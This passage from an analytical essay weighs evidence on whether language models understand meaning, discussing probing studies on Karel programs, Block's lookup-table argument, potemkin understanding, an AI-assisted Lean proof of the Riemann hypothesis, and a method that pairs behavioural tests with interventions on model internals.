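H(meaning | words) = H(meaning | words, context) + I(meaning; context | words)

Words alone can leave a listener uncertain about the intended meaning. Part of this uncertainty remains even for a listener who knows the context, and only the context can resolve the rest. The greater the total uncertainty, the less often any system can recover the intended meaning from the words alone. If the words leave three meanings equally likely, for instance, no system can be right more than a third of the time.

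Cheng and Cotterell tested this on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?". In this data, 20.3% of the lines left out a pronoun. The highest possible accuracy at naming the right pronoun was calculated to be about 93%. A crude rule of using the pronoun if it is there and "I" otherwise scored 85%. Six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters did not score considerably higher, even though three of them had also been trained on images.

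The theorem is sound, but it limits what anyone can learn from one line of dialogue. A Mandarin speaker who saw only that line would face the same limit, and no one would conclude that the speaker hadn't learned what pronouns mean. A model in ordinary use can also use the earlier conversation, which counts as context in this framework. The theorem is therefore about interpreting a sentence without its context, whereas Bender and Koller's claim is about what a learner can acquire from text.

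### A language model that writes robot programs

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested the claim about unit tests. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and markers. The robot's five commands are move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. The training text contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each program followed five pairs of grids, written as tokens, that showed the robot's world before and after the program ran, but not the states in between.

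Researchers trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token. Given five new pairs of grids, it succeeded 92.4% of the time in writing a program that produced all five results. This success rate stayed at around 10% for the first half of training and rose from 25% to over 90% in the last quarter.

Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at each point as the model wrote a program. In the second half of the model's training, the probes' accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

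A flexible probe might have done the work itself, however. If the activations merely listed the commands so far, the probe could have learned to carry them out. To check this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, worked out where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes on the same activations. A mere list of commands should serve any set of meanings equally well. These are the combined scores for the robot's current state:

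| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The scores fell every time, which counts against the list. Swapping left and right caused only a small drop, but a probe can easily turn the robot's real path into its mirror image, so we would expect a small drop if the activations held the real path.

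The control doesn't rule out that the activations just hold a copy of the grids in the model's input, along with the list of commands. Those grids show where the robot ends up under the real meanings, so a probe reading such a copy would also do better on the real meanings than on the altered ones. Jin and Rinard also changed the meanings that the probes had to learn, not the activations, so their experiment doesn't show that the model uses what the probes found. The edits to Othello-GPT's activations did show this for that model.

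They also report signs that the model represents states the robot hasn't reached yet, but this evidence is weaker. Two steps ahead, the most flexible probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the robot's current state won't change. One step ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption, scoring 79.2% compared with 83.9%.

Bender and Koller can fairly reply that this model saw inputs and outputs, which they left out of their Java example and count as partial grounding. But the model learned to use them just by predicting tokens, without anyone equipping it to recognise or interpret them. Bender and Koller were therefore wrong to think a model would need to be equipped in this way, at least for a very small language. They also define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and by that definition the model learned a good deal of meaning from text.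 It could do so because Karel's whole world fits into a few lines of tokens. The world of coconuts and bears is too large for that, and although people have written a great deal about both, how much of that world their writing describes is still an open question for ordinary language.

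## What evidence could decide between the rival accounts?

Bender and Koller expected that a system that learns only from text would eventually reveal its lack of understanding, as the octopus does when the bear appears. But in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block had already described a machine that he thought obviously had no intelligence, even though its behavior would never show this.

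### The stored conversation

A list of every conversation that two people could type in an hour would be extremely long but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A huge team of programmers could keep only the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the second speaker a steady personality, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge typed a sentence, a machine would find the stored conversations that begin with it, pick one at random and print the next line. When the judge answered, the machine would look for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

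The machine passes any hour-long conversation test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, strings of 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10^400 entries for conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Leaving out the nonsense, which makes up most of these strings, hardly helps. Block discusses an estimate that allows only 10^15 sensible sentences of 20 words, but an hour's conversation of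 100 such sentences still gives 10^1500 possibilities.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the largest possible table could keep up:

t = log₂(αr³) / β

Here r is the radius of the memory in light-seconds, α is the number of bits that fit in a sphere one light-second in radius, and β is the rate at which speech conveys information, about 17 bits per second. At that rate, each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Shieber assumed a memory the size of the universe with one bit in every Planck volume, which is far smaller than an atom. That memory would run out after 37 seconds. Most of it would also be too far away to consult in time, which reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A memory one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

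Block accepts that his machine may be physically impossible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, and a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute a definition. But existing language models must be physically possible, so the counting reply shows that none of them works by looking up whole conversations.

### Smaller tables

The counting reply does not rule out a program that builds its answers from parts. The adding program that combines a last digit with a rough estimate answers 10,000 questions with 541 stored entries. An n-gram model with backoff can score any text, although it stores only word sequences from its training text. Block also anticipated this, and suggested a hybrid of a few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like those of the chat program ELIZA. Such tricks only postpone the point at which the table becomes too large,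 but he thought they might postpone it long enough for the hybrid to match an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things.

Models also retrieve some text whole. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* found copied passages of more than 1,000 words, mainly where the training data repeated the same text. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, therefore propose look-up as the null hypothesis, the explanation that researchers assume until evidence rules it out. Psychologists who study animals have long used a similar rule. Look-up is a sensible default because large networks can memorise even random labels for millions of examples. A correct answer to a question that was in the training data is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond look-up.

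*Representation in large language models* (2025) interprets the "haphazard stitching" of the 2021 paper as a look-up table learned in training. It concludes that recent tests strongly suggest models do not always use such a table. A model may still look up some answers and compute others.

*Skill-Mix* (2023) uses a counting argument to show that some of GPT-4's output was new. The test asks a model to write a short text on a given topic that shows k particular skills. Suppose the training data has L sentences, each skill occurs in a share pₛ of them, and the topic occurs in a share pₜ. A particular combination of skills and topic then occurs about pₛᵏpₜL times. If this number is below two thirds of the model's success rate, more than a third of its successful combinations must be new. GPT-4 got full marks about 12% of the time with five skills and 8% with six, which was high enough to meet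 this condition. The calculation multiplies the frequencies as if the skills were independent, so it underestimates how often writers combine skills that go well together. The result is still reasonable evidence against retrieval, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 combined the skills by a general method or by rules of thumb.

### Exams made for people

Exams let a teacher judge a student's understanding from a few questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

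They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant string 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if not. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a smallest set S of questions that works as a test for people: for every interpretation f that people actually hold,

if f = f* on S, then f = f* everywhere

A model has potemkin understanding if f = f* on S but f ≠ f* somewhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades put up to look like real settlements.

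For example, suppose people misunderstand "haiku" in only two ways, as a 5-8-5 poem or as any three-line poem. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because anyone who rejects it must understand the word correctly. But a model might reject that poem because it is about a train, and then accept a 5-8-5 poem about a frog. No person misunderstands the word that way, so the examiner didn't think to test for it.

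Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then asked the models to recognise examples of the concepts, write examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

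The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on concepts the model had defined correctly. It was 0.40 for both writing and editing. For recognising examples it was 0.55, but this figure is scaled so that guessing gives 1, so about 28% of the answers were wrong.

In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2%. In an automatic version, whenever a model answered a standard exam question correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them both correctly and slightly incorrectly, and then grade the answers. The grades were wrong 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may also accept its own mistakes.

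These two tests rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most inconsistent in the simpler test but among the three best in the automatic one. o3-mini was the best in the simpler test but worse than average in the automatic one. The tests may therefore measure different weaknesses. A mismatch in the automatic test also doesn't necessarily reflect a misunderstood concept, since the question may be ambiguous or a supposedly incorrect answer may be right.

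Mancoridis and colleagues address the objection that a definition alone is too small a keystone. They simulated larger keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found that this improved later performance only modestly. They also address the objection that the tasks may be hard for people too, by giving examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. Scores from people on the same tasks would be a much better reply, because people who can define a concept don't always apply it correctly either, as the mistakes about 798 showed.

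The study is good evidence that exam scores gave too favourable a picture of the models it tested. It is weaker evidence that the models had no grasp of the concepts, because a model can fail to use information it has. BERT made errors on the word-overlap test for this reason, and GPT-4o's bad rhymes may have a similar explanation. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its rates are not a guide to the models of late 2026.

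### A proof that nobody had written

Newer models have produced a very different kind of behavioural evidence. De Toffoli and Duede list the main mathematical results of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in September OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

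Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof refutes the claim that language models can't go beyond known results. Claude also couldn't have retrieved the whole proof, because none existed before.

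Whether a proof checked in Lean rules out recombination depends on what is being recombined. A proof with 100 steps and ten plausible ways to continue at each step has 10^100 possible routes. Lean can confirm that a finished route is valid, but it can't select which routes to try. A system that joined familiar phrases according to how often they occur together would therefore almost certainly never finish. A system that combines known techniques in new ways might succeed, but a good deal of human mathematics is also done this way.

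Melanie Mitchell discusses the Erdős result in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview recorded in July and published in August, before the Riemann proof. She considers bringing two unexpected ideas together and making them work to be creative. But she compares the result to EURISKO, a program from decades ago that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left people to pick out the few interesting ones. She wants to know how many wrong paths the newer system followed and how it identified the right one. She also doubts that it makes sense to talk about transfer to new areas when a model's training data may cover nearly all of written mathematics.

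Lean removes part of EURISKO's weakness, since it can reject invalid proofs without human help. Mitchell's question about wrong paths still matters, because a system that succeeds on its tenth attempt chooses its steps far better than one that succeeds on its ten-millionth. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The proof therefore came from a model, a person and a proof checker working together, and it doesn't show what the model would have done alone.

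The proof doesn't show that Claude intended to tell anyone anything. It also doesn't settle whether text can teach a model what words for physical things refer to, because Lean checks only a proof's form. And a model that is consistent in number theory could still give contradictory directions through Manhattan. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes a similar unevenness within mathematics. Idrissi uses language models to look for proofs and counterexamples, but finds that their explanations make the key point hard to find and has seen little sustained theory-building from them.

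De Toffoli and Duede object to the word "proof". They hold that a proof must be something mathematicians can share and follow, and must give people understanding. A reader who follows a proof has their own reasons to believe the theorem, and doesn't have to trust a computer's result. By this definition, millions of lines that nobody can follow are not a proof, even if every line is correct.

This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians should want, but it doesn't help much to decide what happens inside a model, because understanding in their sense depends on the readers. A version of 76,000 lines existed within five days of the first, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A later version might be short enough for people to follow, but that wouldn't change how Claude found the original. Idrissi says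 that knowing a theorem is true has value, but that the work isn't done until someone understands why.

### Joining the two kinds of evidence

Behaviour can refute one account, but it usually fits several others. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. According to Mitchell, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans when the horse couldn't see the questioner, and when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans failed both tests because he had been reading people's faces. More ordinary sums would not have revealed this, since a horse that calculates and a horse that reads faces would both get them right.

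*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models. The researchers described fictional languages that combine rare features with features found in no known language, so familiar patterns often lead to wrong answers. The models' answers shifted towards what the descriptions predict, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, although performance varied between models. This is good evidence against the claim that models can use only surface patterns. The paper attributes the result to the models' grasp of meaning. That is harder to establish, because a critic can accept that a model follows written rules without accepting that it knows what they are about.

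To learn how a model follows such rules, researchers have to look inside it as well. A combined test has five steps:

1. State the rival hypotheses precisely enough that each predicts an output for every input.
2. Find inputs for which the predictions differ.
3. Look for an internal variable that one hypothesis requires and the others don't.
4. Change that variable and compare the output with each prediction.
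5. Measure how much of the behaviour the variable doesn't explain.

Take the claim that a language model follows a story without any record of the situation it describes. Here are two short stories:

- Story A: Mia puts the key in the drawer. Tom puts the letter in the jar. The key is in the…
- Story B: Mia puts the key in the drawer. Tom swaps the contents of the jar and the drawer. The key is in the…

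Three simple hypotheses predict different pairs of answers:

| Hypothesis | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats the last place mentioned | jar | drawer |
| The model repeats the place from the last sentence that mentioned the key | drawer | drawer |
| The model keeps track of where the key is | drawer | jar |

If the model answers "drawer" and then "jar", only the last hypothesis remains. But someone could add a rule that the word "swaps" reverses the answer. A story with two swaps would refute this rule, but a longer rule could replace it. This could go on for a long time, so at some point it makes sense to examine the model's internals.

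If the model keeps track of the key, it must have a variable for the key's location after the first sentence. Researchers can train a probe to find this variable, with an untrained network as a control. Like the Golden Gate Bridge direction that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, the variable should respond to the key's location however the story words it, not change with the letter's location, and affect the output.

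An interchange intervention can test this effect. The researchers run the model on "Mia puts the key in the jar", save the variable, and copy it into story B at the end of the first sentence. A model that tracks the key should now place it in the jar, apply Tom's swap and change its answer from "jar" to "drawer". If the copied activations only made the model more likely to repeat the word "jar", the answer would stay "jar". An unchanged answer could also mean that the model is still reading "drawer" directly from the first sentence, so the researchers should try other layers and positions before they reject the hypothesis. They should also test with names and places that they didn't use to find the variable, to guard against an overly flexible alignment.

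Suppose the answer changes as predicted in 820 of 1,000 trials, and replacing the variable with its average value lowers accuracy on such stories from 95% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The variable then accounts for 35 of the 45 percentage points above guessing. The other ten apparently come from something else, perhaps a simpler rule that works in parallel. If most of the 180 failed trials involve long stories, the variable probably works only for shorter ones.

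This result would show that the model has a local world model for stories about keys and uses it most of the time. It would refute the claim that the model keeps no record of the situation in such stories. It would not show that the model keeps such a record when it summarises a contract.

The work on Othello-GPT is a nearly complete example of this procedure, since researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board and also found behaviour that the board alone doesn't explain.

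For some claims, the procedure fails at the first step. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they assert. It treats the parrot comparison as a claim about what a model could compute at all, by analogy with n-gram models, which can't add two numbers of arbitrary length if n is fixed. Many other arguments concern what a model could learn from a feasible amount of data. Both kinds can be stated precisely, though we are usually far from being able to prove them. The argument that language isn't a computational process at all is hard to state formally.

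The table lists the main claims about language models, including those that people make under the name "stochastic parrot".

| Claim about a model | Result that would count for it | Result that would count against it | Could any result decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It retrieves stored answers | It succeeds only on questions from its training data | It answers questions that no stored text answers | Yes, one task at a time |
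| It uses only short runs of words | Its predictions stop improving after a few words of context | Its predictions keep improving over thousands of characters | Yes, and the tested models fail this description |
| It relies on a particular shortcut | It makes errors exactly where the shortcut fails | It is right where the shortcut fails | Yes, once someone states the shortcut |
| It uses a bag of heuristics, not a general procedure | Each new range of inputs needs separately learned rules | The same parts, or rules from one template, handle every range | Yes for clear cases, but mixtures are common |
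| It has a world model | Editing the represented state changes the output as predicted, even in new situations | Such edits fail for every plausible description of the state | Yes if the edits work; failure may only mean a wrong description |
| Its world model is consistent everywhere | It treats histories that lead to the same state alike, even after detours | It allows something after one history that it rules out after an equivalent one | One clear failure refutes it; no finite test confirms it |
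| It understands the concepts it can define | It applies them as well as people who can define them | It fails where those people succeed | Yes, if researchers test people too and agree that this is understanding |
| It has communicative intent | An internal goal concerning the reader controls what it writes | A thorough search finds no such goal | Only after people agree on what counts as intent |
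| It can't learn meaning from text alone | It can't match words to things even after a few examples | It matches the remaining words correctly after a few examples | Partly; the rest depends on the definition of meaning |
| It lacks an ingredient that no computation can supply | None | None | No |
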